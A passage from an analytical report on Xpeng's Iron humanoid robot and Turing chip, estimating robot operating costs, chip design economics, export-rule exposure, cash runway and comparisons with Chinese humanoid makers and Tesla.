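At ordinary prices, token fees would also bring in little. One Turing chip can generate about 20 tokens a second, or 72,000 an hour. If Iron talked without pause for 3,000 hours a year and Xpeng charged an assumed 10 yuan per million tokens, the customer would pay 2,160 yuan a year. Xpeng would have to charge far more per token or earn most of its subscription income from skills.

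Other companies will be able to develop those skills on an open platform Xpeng plans to offer, with programming tools and adaptable skill packages. Partners will sell their work through a Skills Store and a Model Store. A hotel supplier, for example, could teach Iron to check in guests, and every hotel with an Iron could then download the skill. This would help Xpeng enter trades it doesn't know, but developers will want many robots in use before they invest.

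A bad robot skill could do more harm than a bad phone app, because it could swing an arm into a customer. Xpeng will need limits on speed and force that no downloaded skill can override, and it will have to retest skills whenever it changes the robot's hands or body. It will also have to settle who pays if a partner's skill injures somebody, since the partner may have written the faulty command but Xpeng's safety monitor should have stopped it.

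### What an hour of Iron's work might cost

The table gives an estimated annual cost for one Iron in a shop open ten hours a day, 350 days a year. All prices are assumptions, since Xpeng has published none.

| Item | Assumption | Yuan per year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 200,000 yuan, spread over three years | 66,700 |
| Subscription | 2,000 yuan a month | 24,000 |
| Repairs | 10% of the purchase price a year | 20,000 |
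| Staff help | Three interventions of ten minutes a day, at 40 yuan an hour | 7,000 |
| Electricity | 7 kilowatt-hours a day at 0.8 yuan each | 2,000 |
| Total | | 119,700 |

Iron works for 90 minutes and then charges for 20, so it is available for about 8.2 hours of a ten-hour day, or 2,860 hours a year. Each available hour costs 42 yuan. If visitors need it half the time, each useful hour costs 84 yuan. A human guide who is paid 40 yuan an hour and is also busy half the time costs 80 yuan per useful hour. The guide can also close a sale or carry boxes.

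On these assumptions the robot roughly breaks even, so small changes to them determine whether it makes or loses money. With 12 interventions a day instead of three, a useful hour would cost 98 yuan. If the purchase price were halved and repair costs fell with it, that hour would cost 53 yuan. Iron can also charge while standing, so a robot receptionist could perhaps keep answering questions while plugged in.

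Xpeng advertises round-the-clock work, which could lower the hourly cost considerably. If the shop opened 20 hours a day and the costs of staff help and electricity doubled, each hour the robot was available would cost about 22 yuan. But longer hours save money only where there are customers at night and staff to help the robot. Selling medicine at night is a more promising use than showing cars.

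### Conditions for working in homes

Xpeng wants to sell Iron to commercial customers first and eventually to households. Other companies are already pursuing home use. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) describes 1X's Neo, a soft, slow-moving humanoid that costs $20,000, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs human help.

A home is a harder place for Iron to work than a shop. In a shop, an employee can use one of Iron's emergency stops, which Gasgoo lists as an app, physical buttons and a remote control. At home, the only person nearby may be a small child or somebody who can't get up. Iron would have to stop safely by itself and fall much more gently than the current version does.

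Household chores also require better hands. A robot can guide shoppers without touching anything, but chores involve handling wet dishes, tangled clothes and tight lids. At AI Day, He Xiaopeng said Iron was suited to stable, repetitive tasks, and few chores are that predictable.

The less a robot is used, the harder it is to recover its cost. If a $20,000 robot lasted five years and did two hours of chores a day, it would cost about $5.50 per hour before repairs and subscriptions. That might be cheap compared with hiring a cleaner in Zurich but expensive in Guangzhou, where a human cleaner would also finish the work sooner.

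Iron's onboard computing should protect privacy at home as it does in a shop, but if the robot needs remote help, the person helping may have to look through its cameras. Its memory for faces would also include guests who never agreed to be remembered. Owners would need an easy way to see and delete those memories, and to erase them all before selling the robot.

### How to judge the launch

Four figures would show whether Iron has become a working product. Each can also mislead if Xpeng chooses a flattering definition.

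| Measure | What to count | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Paid units outside Xpeng | Robots that unrelated customers have bought and still use after six months | Free trials, letters of intent, and sales to Xpeng's partners or investors |
| Hours between failures | Working hours divided by all faults that stop the robot | Including charging time, or leaving out faults the robot clears by restarting |
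| Human interventions per shift | Every time a person helps, on site or remotely | Leaving out remote help or help from Xpeng's own engineers |
| Cost per useful hour | All costs, divided by hours spent on work the customer needs | Dividing by all the hours the robot is switched on |

Iron would need to run for about 250 hours between failures to fail only once a month in a shop like the one above. Xpeng could measure this in its own shops before the launch. A hundred robots working eight hours a day for 30 days would run for a total of 24,000 hours. At one failure every 250 hours, they would fail 96 times, enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 20%.

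## Paying for the chip, securing its supply and selling it to others

Each Iron that Xpeng builds needs three Turing chips, and what they cost depends mostly on how many cars the company sells. Designing a chip requires years of engineers' salaries, expensive software and a set of masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the circuits. Xpeng pays for all this once, whether it makes one chip or a million. It then pays to manufacture, package and test each chip. If the design costs F, each chip costs c to make and Xpeng makes N of them, the full cost per chip is

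F/N + c.

There is little public information about how much Xpeng has invested in its chips. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *XPeng's New SUV Shows How EV-Makers Are Reducing Reliance on Nvidia* (2025) puts the total at billions of yuan. If the total were 2 billion yuan, it would come to 10,000 yuan for each of the 200,000 chips that Xpeng had shipped by March 2026. Spread over a million chips, close to the 2026 target that Internet Info Agency (2026) reported, it would be 2,000 yuan per chip.

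Making the chip probably costs much less than that first figure. If a silicon wafer costs 65,000 yuan and yields 100 working chips, each chip costs 650 yuan, or perhaps 1,000 after packaging and testing. Yole Group sells a detailed estimate of the real cost but doesn't publish it. On these assumptions, making a million chips instead of 200,000 would cut the full cost per chip from 11,000 yuan to 3,000, while halving the manufacturing cost would save only 500.

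### Can Xpeng ship a million chips a year?

If Xpeng meets its fourth-quarter forecast, it will deliver about 456,000 cars in 2026, so a million chips would average 2.2 per car. That would be the average if 60% of buyers chose three chips and the rest chose one. According to Caixin's summary, Xpeng expected 60% of G7 buyers to choose the three-chip Ultra. But the G7 costs much more than the Mona M03, which appears to have a single chip, and some cars delivered early in the year still had Nvidia processors.

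The GX makes the target easier to reach because each car appears to have four chips. The 20,000 GXs that Xpeng delivered in the third quarter would have needed about 80,000 chips. "Shipped" may also include chips in Volkswagen's cars or in a warehouse. The target is possible but ambitious. At 600,000 chips, the design cost would be about 3,300 yuan per chip.

### What the robot adds

A thousand Iron robots a year would use 3,000 chips. Adding them to a million car chips lowers the design cost of each car chip by six yuan, from 2,000 yuan to 1,994.

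The robot benefits far more from the arrangement. If the whole design cost were spread over 3,000 chips, it would add 667,000 yuan to each chip and 2 million to each robot. But a robot start-up would buy processors from Nvidia rather than design a chip for so few robots, so Iron's real saving is the difference between Nvidia's price and Xpeng's cost. If that were 3,000 yuan per chip, Iron would save 9,000 yuan on its three chips, less than 5% of the 200,000-yuan purchase price assumed in the example of a shop robot.

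These proportions would reverse if Xpeng met a much bolder target. He Xiaopeng said in November 2025 that he wanted to sell more than a million robots a year by 2030, according to Yicai's *Xpeng’s Third-Quarter Loss Shrinks 79%* (2025). A million robots with three chips each would need three million chips a year, three times as many as Xpeng hopes to ship in 2026. But by then the robots will probably use a later chip with its own design cost.

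### The saving against Nvidia

Designing a chip pays off once the saving per chip, multiplied by the number made, exceeds the design cost. In his CNBC interview, Brian Gu said that Turing had a cost advantage over the chips it replaced but gave no figure. The nearest comparison is NIO, whose own chips cut its costs by about 10,000 yuan per car, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's page.

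NIO's older cars had four Orin-X chips, so the saving may be about 2,500 yuan for each chip removed. An Xpeng Max car now has one Turing chip instead of two Orin-X chips, which would save 5,000 yuan at the same rate. The table shows how many chips Xpeng would have to make to recover its design costs at this saving and at two lower ones.

| Saving per Turing chip (yuan) | Chips needed to recover 2 billion yuan | Chips needed if a second design costs another 2 billion |
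|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 2,500 | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| 5,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |

The bottom row probably overstates Turing's advantage, because Orin-X is an old chip. A carmaker choosing today would compare Turing with Nvidia's Thor-U, which may offer more computing power per yuan.

Xpeng may gain more from customers who pay for extra chips than from the saving. Buyers of a 2026 G6 pay 20,000 yuan more for an Ultra with three chips than for a Max with one. If each additional chip costs 1,000 yuan to make and its memory another 2,000, Xpeng keeps 14,000 yuan, and about 143,000 such buyers would cover the assumed design cost. Part of the 20,000 yuan pays for the larger driving model, which needs the extra chips. Xpeng could have charged for the same model on Nvidia's Thor, but Nvidia would then have received part of that money.

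Xpeng can't recover the money it has spent on Turing, so it should keep using the chip as long as making one costs less than buying an equivalent. It can still decide whether to pay for a successor. Caixin reported in a 2025 summary that Xpeng was developing one for testing by 2026. If Thor's price falls or Thor's successor is much better, designing a second chip could be a mistake even if Turing was a success.

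### Who makes the chip

TSMC makes Turing in a 7-nanometre process, according to Yole Group's findings rather than an announcement by Xpeng. TechNode (2025) gives the same process but doesn't name the manufacturer.

If TSMC makes the Turing chip, US export rules matter, because they also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Under its October 2023 rules, the US Commerce Department scored a chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processed, without counting operations skipped through sparsity. A chip that was neither designed nor marketed for data centres needed US permission if it scored 4,800 or more.

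Xpeng does not state the precision or sparsity behind its 750 TOPS rating, so the rating alone does not show whether the chip legally needs permission. If the chip performs 750 trillion full 8-bit operations a second, it scores 6,000 and needs permission. If the rating assumes sparsity, as ChinaEVHome believes, the score is about 3,000. Nvidia's Thor scores about 4,100. The lower figure for Turing is more plausible, because a foundry would be reluctant to make hundreds of thousands of restricted chips for a Chinese company.

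A low score does not guarantee that a chip will stay unrestricted. In January 2025 the Commerce Department began presuming that chips made in processes of about 16 nanometres or finer were restricted unless the manufacturer could show otherwise, for instance with a transistor count from a trusted packaging company. The US government could also lower the threshold. A successor twice as fast as Turing would score about 6,000 even on the favourable reading, so the rules may limit Xpeng's next chip more than this one.

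The Chinese government has for years encouraged carmakers to buy more of their chips at home. Turing is designed in China, but a chip made at a TSMC factory in Taiwan only partly serves that aim. If Beijing set a quota for chips manufactured in China, Turing might not count towards it.

### Memory, which Xpeng has to buy

Designing its own processor does not protect Xpeng from rising memory prices. On the November earnings call, James Wu, Xpeng's vice president of finance and accounting, named those prices as one reason it was too early to forecast earnings for 2027, according to Yicai's *Xpeng Gains Despite Widening Loss in Third Quarter* (2026). AI data centres are using so much memory that other buyers have to pay more.

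Each Turing chip reportedly has 64 GB of memory. If the price of memory rose from an assumed 30 yuan per gigabyte to 60, each chip's memory would cost another 1,920 yuan, nearly as much as the chip's share of the design cost if that cost were spread over a million chips. A GX with four chips would cost 7,680 yuan more to build. Xpeng's average gross profit in the third quarter was about 24,000 yuan per car.

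Carmakers that buy Thor need memory too, so higher memory prices wouldn't necessarily put Xpeng at a disadvantage. Xpeng is more exposed to them than most, though, because it plans to use several chips per machine, each with its own memory. It could use less memory in cheap cars. The base of VLA 2.0 Lite takes up 0.65 GB at 8 bits, so a car that runs only Lite and a few small cabin functions could probably manage with much less than 64 GB.

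### What Xpeng could do if supplies stopped

Stockpiling chips would be the quickest remedy. Xpeng needs about 126,000 chips a month at its fourth-quarter delivery rate and 2.2 chips per car. At the assumed 1,000 yuan per chip, making six months' supply would cost about 750 million yuan, less than 2% of Xpeng's cash. The company would risk being left with old chips when the successor arrives.

Xpeng could also go back to Nvidia. The software that Sia describes already runs the reduced driving model on Orin-X, so the company has recent experience moving its models between chips. The full model would need something closer to Thor, new computer boards and months of testing. Switching back would help after a factory fire or a manufacturing defect, but it would help less against stricter US rules, because if Turing scores 3,000, a lower threshold would restrict Thor first.

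Caixin's summary names two Chinese suppliers, Huawei and Horizon Robotics, whose chips many carmakers use. Xpeng might instead ask SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to produce Turing. SMIC has made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei, but its process differs from TSMC's, so Xpeng would have to adapt the circuit layout, pay for new masks and repeat the automotive tests. That could easily take more than a year, and Xpeng would then compete with Huawei for scarce capacity. The stockpile is good value partly because these alternatives would take so long.

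### Volkswagen, the first customer

Selling the chip to others would spread its cost further. So far Volkswagen is the only other carmaker known to use it. The two companies began cooperating in 2023 with plans for two electric cars, Gasgoo reports, and in 2024 added work on the electronic architecture, the network of computers and wiring that connects a car's functions. In August 2025 they agreed to extend the architecture to Volkswagen's petrol and plug-in hybrid cars in China from 2027.

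The first Volkswagen with Turing, the Zhongyu 08, came off the line at the company's Anhui plant on 13 March 2026. It has Xpeng's driver assistance as standard, and a version with VLA 2.0 followed in September. A second jointly developed model, the Zhongyu 09, went on sale on 24 October. Extending the architecture to petrol cars doesn't necessarily mean more Turing chips, since a car can use it without an expensive driving computer.

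If Volkswagen sold 50,000 cars a year with two chips each, it would add 100,000 chips to Xpeng's million and cut the design cost per chip from 2,000 yuan to about 1,820. That saving is useful and far larger than the one from Iron, but the engineering work that comes with the chips is worth more. In the third quarter, Xpeng's services and other business had a gross margin of 67.1%, compared with 13.1% for cars, and brought in 11% of revenue and almost 40% of gross profit.

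These figures make licensing look steadier and more profitable than it is. The category also includes parts, accessories and carbon credits, and Gasgoo identifies the credits as the main reason the category's revenue grew. Volkswagen pays for much of the work when a project reaches a milestone. Xpeng reached a large milestone in the second quarter but none of similar size in the third, which 孙 gives as one reason its overall gross margin fell from 20.7% to 18.9%. A fee for every chip or car would be smaller at first but would arrive every month.

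Volkswagen is also a shareholder in Xpeng, so it can benefit if the business grows, and it has had years to examine the technology closely. Its use of Turing shows that the chip can meet a large carmaker's requirements, but is weaker evidence that a company with no stake in Xpeng would buy it.

### AI Engineering

He Xiaopeng told the Financial Times in June 2025 that Xpeng was discussing the chip with Volkswagen and other carmakers and wanted "long-term partners", according to TechNode. In September 2026, TechNode's *Xpeng plans to offer its technology stack to more overseas automakers* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Xpeng was seeking foreign customers beyond Volkswagen. As of December 2026, Xpeng has not announced a second carmaker as a buyer of Turing.

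The company formally launched this business at the Paris Motor Show in October under the name XPENG AI Engineering. Customers can buy a complete vehicle platform, factory tools, or individual parts such as batteries, motors, the Turing chip and the driving system. Gasgoo's *XPENG Presents XPENG AI ENGINEERING, Opens Smart Vehicle and Physical AI Partnerships* (2026) also lists an "AI Box" that can run a 30-billion-parameter model. Xpeng says its factory tools cut inspection time by 41 minutes per car and the annual cost of electrical tests on the line by 95%. A second catalogue covers robotaxis, humanoids, flying cars and a foundation model for the physical world.

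Gasgoo reports that several companies have enquired, though enquiries may not lead to orders. The factory tools may be the easiest to sell, because a carmaker can try them on one production line and remove them if they disappoint, whereas a chip commits the buyer for the life of a car model.

Gu told CNBC that he also wants to sell Turing to robot companies, according to TechNode. Xpeng's WorldGPT model is meant to support this. Gasgoo reports that the model is learning from robot arms and boats that Xpeng doesn't make. A maker of such machines might want a chip that comes with a model already trained on similar machines, and its products wouldn't compete with Iron.

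Xpeng's direct profit from selling chips would be modest. If it sold 200,000 a year to other companies and earned 2,000 yuan on each, it would make 400 million yuan, about two weeks of its current research spending. Chip sales would be more valuable as a way to win longer contracts for driving software and engineering.

### Why rivals may refuse, and what Xpeng can offer them

A carmaker that designs a car around Turing depends on a competitor for five years or more. If chips ran short, Xpeng would have to choose between supplying its own cars and the customer's. Xpeng could release a new driving model to its own buyers six months earlier than to the customer's. It would also learn the customer's sales plans from its chip orders, and might see recordings from the customer's cars. If losses forced Xpeng to abandon the chip, the customer would have to redesign the car's computer.

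Nvidia doesn't sell cars, so it has no reason to favour one carmaker over another in this way. It also has experience supporting outside engineers, who need to know a chip's power draw, memory bandwidth and numerical formats before designing a computer around it. Xpeng may supply these specifications privately, but it hasn't published them, and robot start-ups often choose a chip by buying a developer kit and trying it.

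US law is a further obstacle for global carmakers. A US rule adopted in January 2025 bars cars from using software for Level 3 and higher automated driving made by companies linked to China, starting with the 2027 model year. A manufacturer that sells in the US would need a second system there and would lose some of the saving from using Xpeng's.

Xpeng's best reply is that carmakers already buy vital parts from competitors, such as batteries from BYD, when the price and quality are right. A contract can reserve a share of chip production for the customer, set a deadline for delivering new software and require that the customer's recordings stay on the customer's own servers. Xpeng could also deposit the chip's design files with a third party, who would release them if Xpeng stopped making the chip. Volkswagen has evidently found terms it can accept.

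Such terms won't persuade a close rival like NIO, which has its own chip and competes for the same buyers. They may persuade foreign manufacturers that need competitive driver assistance in China quickly, or smaller companies that could never afford to develop a chip. Their orders would also help Xpeng demonstrate the chip's value. An outside buyer would compare Turing with Thor before signing, so a few orders from companies without shares in Xpeng would be better evidence than any TOPS rating.

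### How long Xpeng can keep paying

Xpeng lost 870 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of 24.28 billion. Its gross profit was about 4.6 billion. According to its third-quarter results, sales and administration took 2.78 billion of that, leaving 1.8 billion for research that cost 2.85 billion. Interest and other income covered part of the gap.

Turing accounts for a small part of Xpeng's research spending. Assuming it costs 2 billion yuan over five years, that is 400 million a year, or about 4% of the 9.5 billion that Internet Info Agency reports Xpeng spent on research in 2025. The driving model and the humanoid each cost several times as much as Turing. Cancelling the successor chip would therefore do little to help Xpeng break even.

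*XPENG posts record Q3 revenue and vehicle deliveries* (Monika, 2026) reports that Xpeng had 45.41 billion yuan in cash and deposits at the end of September, 4.93 billion more than in June. Cash doesn't usually grow during a loss, but the increase may have come from the robot business, which raised more than $900 million (about 6 billion yuan) from outside investors. If that money arrived during the quarter, the rest of the company used about 1.1 billion yuan.

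Comparing totals a year apart reduces the effect of payment timing. XPENG (2025) reported 48.33 billion yuan at the end of September 2025, including restricted cash. The total has since fallen by about 2.9 billion. If the current figure includes the robot investment, the fall without that investment would be 9 billion. The table shows how long the cash would last under different assumptions. The third row applies a five-point fall in the car margin to third-quarter sales.

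| Assumption | Cash used per quarter (billion yuan) | Time until the cash is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Cash use equals the third-quarter net loss | 0.87 | 13 years |
| Same pace as the past year, without the robot investment | 2.2 | 5 years |
| Car margin falls by five percentage points | 1.95 | 6 years |
| Gross profit covers sales and administration but no research | 2.85 | 4 years |

A carmaker would be in trouble long before its cash ran out, because it owes suppliers large sums and they may demand faster payment if they grow nervous. If Xpeng had to keep 20 billion yuan in reserve, the five years in the second row would fall to slightly less than three. That is still enough time to launch Iron and the YOYO-01 and find out whether anyone wants them, but to wait for a million robots a year in 2030, Xpeng would need better results from cars or more money from investors.

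He Xiaopeng wants the car business to become profitable and generate cash to support the rest of the company. This is realistic, since Xpeng made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2025, and the expected jump in deliveries should help. But the company told investors that its car margin may fall slightly in the fourth quarter as the cheaper Mona L05 makes up more of its sales.

Exports are the most profitable part of Xpeng's car business. 孙 reports that their gross margin is more than twice that of domestic sales. But from 1 April 2027, China will cut the value-added tax refund on exported electric cars from 13% to 9%, adding a cost of roughly 4% of the export price. If exports bring in 25% of car revenue, Xpeng would lose about 200 million yuan per quarter at third-quarter sales, equal to nearly 25% of its recent loss. Building cars in Austria, Malaysia and Indonesia can avoid some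 of this cost, and higher prices may recover more of it.

The robot business has some protection from these problems because it now has its own investors, whose $900 million would cover about two years of humanoid research at the 2026 rate. Xpeng kept control, but at a valuation of $6.3 billion the new shareholders own roughly a seventh of the business, and they will care what it pays its parent for the three Turing chips in each robot. Three chips cost 3,000 yuan at the assumed manufacturing cost, or 9,000 yuan if they also carry a full share of the design cost, spread over a million chips.

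## Comparing Xpeng with other Chinese embodied AI companies

Other Chinese companies had shipped thousands of humanoid robots before Xpeng was ready to start hardware production of Iron. According to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026), the research firm Counterpoint put worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than 22,000. AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, shipped about 9,700, and Unitree, a Hangzhou company that also makes robot dogs, shipped more than 7,000. Galbot, UBTech and Leju each shipped roughly 650 to 1,100. Xpeng is not in the top five and has yet to sell an Iron to an outside customer.

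### How many robots, and sold to whom

Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the same six months differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). A second Chinese industry body announced more than 40,000 but did not disclose how it counted, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*.

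Small robots may explain much of the gap. UBTech, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, sold 16,123 humanoids in the half-year, of which only 921 were full-size, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). Adding the roughly 15,200 smaller ones to Counterpoint's total would bring it to about 37,000.

Shipments can also exceed sales. In 2025 Unitree built 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, and some customers had not yet accepted their robots at the end of the year. AgiBot has set up at least 17 joint ventures and invested directly in more than 20 companies, according to 钛媒体's *智元冲刺港股IPO，备战具身智能淘汰赛*. Any robots it sold to these related companies would count as shipments, but neither 杨 nor Gasgoo reports how many there were.

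AgiBot finished its 5,000th robot on 8 December 2025, its 10,000th on 30 March 2026 and its 15,000th on 28 June, 凤凰网科技 reports. That pace implies about 9,000 robots in the first half of 2026, which roughly supports the research firms' counts of 8,400 to 9,700. Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* reports that Unitree delivered 18,000 humanoids in seven months. This figure fits worst with the other counts, at more than twice what Counterpoint's count would suggest, but it may include robot dogs.

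### Four companies side by side

The table compares Xpeng with the three robot specialists that publish the most figures. Shipment figures cover the first half of 2026, and most of the other figures come from results and announcements in the second half.

| | Xpeng | Unitree | AgiBot | UBTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped | None to outside customers | 5,900 to more than 7,000 | 8,400 to 9,700 | 921 full-size |
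| Revenue per humanoid (yuan) | None yet | Below 195,000 | Below 240,000 | 640,000, including custom work |
| Main AI chip | Own | Bought | Bought | Bought |
| Models | Own | Own, plus outside partners | Own | Own |
| Main source of real-world data | Its own data factory, then its shops from 2027 | Laboratories and schools | Shows, shops and some factories | Factories and warehouses |
| Factory output | More than 1,000 a month planned | Tens of thousands of robots a year, of all kinds | About 1,700 a month in spring 2026 | Capacity above 500 a month at the end of 2025 |
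| Latest result (yuan) | Loss of 870 million in the third quarter, whole company | Profit of 113 million in the third quarter | Not published | Loss of 339 million in the first half |

The revenue row is a proxy for prices. Unitree's revenue of about 1.15 billion yuan in the first half came partly from robot dogs, so dividing it by 5,900 humanoids gives an upper limit on average revenue per humanoid. AgiBot's limit uses the revenue of almost 2 billion yuan that its co-founder Peng Zhihui disclosed in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The cheapest models cost far less than these averages; Unitree launched its small R1 humanoid in 2025 at 39,900 yuan.

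UBTech's average revenue per robot is high because it mostly sells robots together with custom solutions for industry. That average has fallen 16% from about 760,000 yuan per full-size robot in 2025. UBTech has raised its 2026 forecast for the Walker S, its factory robot, to 5,000. Even if all 921 robots in the first half were Walker S models, it would have to deliver about 680 a month in the second half, more than the capacity it reported at the end of 2025.

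EngineAI, another Shenzhen specialist, publishes too little data to fill a column. Counterpoint ranked Leju fifth for the half-year with 650 humanoids shipped, so by its count EngineAI must have shipped fewer, as must Xiaomi and every other carmaker.

### Specialists that buy their chips

In August 2025 Nvidia named Unitree, AgiBot, UBTech and EngineAI among the first companies to build its Jetson Thor computer into robots. At their volumes, buying a computer makes more sense than designing a chip. If designing a chip costs 2 billion yuan, as assumed for Turing, and a company makes 15,000 humanoids a year for three years, the design would add about 44,000 yuan to the cost of each robot, which is more than the price of Unitree's R1.

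Nvidia launched the Thor module, which includes memory, at $2,999 (about 20,000 yuan) each for orders of 1,000 or more. At the costs assumed for Turing, Iron's three chips and their memory come to about 15,000 yuan, so Xpeng would save 5,000 yuan per robot against a rival that uses one Thor and 25,000 against one that uses two. Even the larger saving is only an eighth of an assumed robot price of 200,000 yuan, and a robotics specialist can avoid the expense in a simple robot. Unitree sells basic versions of its G1 humanoid without an Nvidia computer, and universities that want to run large models can buy a version with one.

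Specialists are much less willing to buy models from other companies. Unitree's research spending rose to 127 million yuan in the third quarter of 2026, three and a half times as much as a year earlier, mainly because of models and the computing to train them, according to *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* (胡, 2026). Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in August that AI models had become the company's largest use of money and people. Unitree is developing its own models and also working with Chinese and foreign model companies.

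The cost of developing embodied AI is already visible in Unitree's results. In the third quarter, revenue rose by 70% but net profit fell by 17%. Gross margin dropped from 58.4% in the first quarter to 50.6% in the third, 凤凰网 reports, and over the nine months research and selling costs grew more than gross profit did. 凤凰网 argues that an established hardware business gives Unitree a better starting point, but that the company still has to pay for models, data and computing.

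AgiBot has gone further than Unitree in developing models. It planned to release GO-3, the next version of its general robot model, in autumn 2026, according to 凤凰网's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). Groups of its wheeled G2 robots already work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. UBTech has put its own emotional model into the U1, a lifelike humanoid for homes, and had taken more than 13,000 orders for the series by September. The orders can be cancelled, but they at least show that consumers are curious.

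So the specialists are becoming integrated too. They make the body, train the models and collect the data, and the chip is the main layer they leave to others. This gives them less influence than Xpeng over the chip's design. Xpeng could give up some arithmetic capacity for more memory bandwidth in Turing's successor, if its car engineers agreed, but Unitree can't ask Nvidia to do the same.

### Carmakers with some of the same assets

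Xiaomi is the carmaker most like Xpeng. It has car factories, shops, driving data and a humanoid that has done trial work in its car plant, and it published MiMo-Embodied, a model trained for both driving and robotics. It has designed a phone processor but uses Nvidia chips for driver assistance. If Xiaomi's robot catches up with Iron while its cars still use Nvidia chips, that would be strong evidence that a carmaker can share models and factories between cars and robots without putting its own chip in both.

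Li Auto has also designed a driving chip, the M100, after several years of buying chips from Nvidia and Horizon Robotics, and it has said that it intends to build humanoids. It now has its own chip, driving model and factory, as Xpeng did a few years ago, so it would be hard to argue that Xpeng's combination is unique. Xpeng's lead is in the robot itself, which it has worked on for eight years.

NIO has a chip with about twice Turing's estimated memory bandwidth but is using AI mainly to run its own business. 徐 reports that NIO has deployed more than 7,500 software agents in development, manufacturing, logistics and customer service. NIO's chairman, Li Bin, expects better demand forecasts to add five to six percentage points to gross margin. This is an early estimate from a company with an interest in it, but five points on Xpeng's third-quarter car sales would be about 1.1 billion yuan,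 enough to turn that quarter's loss into a profit. A humanoid is unlikely to earn Xpeng that much in any quarter of 2027.

The two chairmen also disagree about how large the robot market will be. He Xiaopeng expects robots to overtake cars as the largest industry, and told KrASIA that the robot market could reach $20 trillion in 10 to 20 years, twice his figure for cars. Li Bin thinks the car industry will be the largest user of AI. Li's plan brings returns sooner if he is right, and NIO loses little if he is wrong, because it could still buy robot parts later.

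Other carmakers have bought shares in AgiBot, a robotics specialist. Caixin lists SAIC, a state-owned carmaker in Shanghai, among its shareholders, along with JD and Tencent, and BYD invested in 2023. A minority stake gives a carmaker early access to robots and a share of any profit for a fraction of what Xpeng spends, but no control over the design. BYD could switch to in-house development more easily than most, since it sold about ten times as many cars as Xpeng in 2025 and could spread a chip's design cost over more cars.

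### Suppliers that sell to everyone

Nvidia sells robot makers a chip and gives them much of what Xpeng had to build itself. Its free Isaac simulator and GR00T robot models run on the same family of hardware as the Thor module, so a start-up with 50 engineers can begin with working tools. But its competitors get the same tools, and they all depend on a US company that needs the US government's permission to sell some of its chips in China.

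Huawei and Horizon Robotics offer Chinese alternatives. Huawei agreed in 2025 to work with UBTech on humanoids and can supply data-centre processors, cloud services and models. Horizon's robotics affiliate, D-Robotics, sells boards rated from about ten TOPS to several hundred. A robot lawnmower and a humanoid can therefore use related chips with very different computing power, while Xpeng uses one chip and varies how many it installs in each product.

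Chip suppliers also see problems across many designs. If five customers complain that a chip responds too slowly to joint sensors, Nvidia or D-Robotics can fix the problem for all of them. Xpeng learns only from its own machines and those of a few chip customers. But chip suppliers don't automatically receive their customers' recordings, so they may have little data on tasks such as gripping a cup.

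Some suppliers sell the layer just below the AI models. Huayan, a Guangdong company, makes joints, arms and a control platform that turns any AI model's output into motor commands up to 2,000 times a second, according to 华沿机器人's *截至2026年6月30日止六个月之中期业绩公告* (2026). The company describes this platform as a reliable "cerebellum" that different "brains" can share. In Xpeng's terms, Huayan sells System 0 separately from Systems 1 and 2, and He Xiaopeng considers that separation a weakness.

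Huayan's results don't yet support either view. It supplies many leading humanoid makers, but in the first half of 2026 its revenue rose only 0.6% while the market roughly quadrupled, and its loss tripled to 57 million yuan. Humanoid makers may be producing most of their joints themselves, as Unitree does, or humanoid parts may still be too small a share of Huayan's sales to offset weakness elsewhere.

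### Tesla, the other company with one chip for both

Tesla had the idea of sharing a chip design between cars and a humanoid before Xpeng did. It designs the chip in its cars, and in 2022 it presented its humanoid, Optimus, with a computer based on that chip. The next version, AI5, is also intended for cars and Optimus. Elon Musk said in October 2025 that Tesla had removed the graphics and image signal processors from AI5 to make room for AI computation, and that Samsung and TSMC would both make the chip. Turing has both kinds of processor and, as far as is known, only one manufacturer.

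Musk also said that Tesla could put surplus AI5 chips in its data centres. That would reduce the cost of ordering too many and extend chip sharing to the computers that train its models. Xpeng trains on Nvidia hardware, so it has to find other buyers for surplus Turing chips. Tesla can also spread the design cost over more cars. It delivered more than 1.6 million in 2025, over three times as many as Xpeng expects to deliver in 2026.

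Tesla does not yet have a humanoid business. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Tesla would stop making the Model S and Model X and use the space to build Optimus, with an eventual goal of a million robots a year. He also acknowledged that Optimus was not yet doing a meaningful amount of work in Tesla's factories. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese makers shipped more than 97% of the 19,100 humanoids that Smart Analytics Global counted in the first half of 2026. Tesla and all other foreign makers together therefore shipped fewer than 600.

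Tesla and Xpeng both chose a very difficult robot, with human-like hands and a full-size body, and neither needs early robot sales to survive. These are likelier reasons for their slow progress than sharing a chip with cars. Still, Tesla had a larger fleet and an earlier start with shared chips, and these were not enough to put a humanoid on the market quickly.

He Xiaopeng told KrASIA that Xpeng is more open than Tesla, because partners such as Amap operate parts of its business and each part can demonstrate its value separately. This difference could matter for robots because, even if Iron sells badly, Xpeng can still sell Turing chips to companies whose robots sell well.

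### The case for integration

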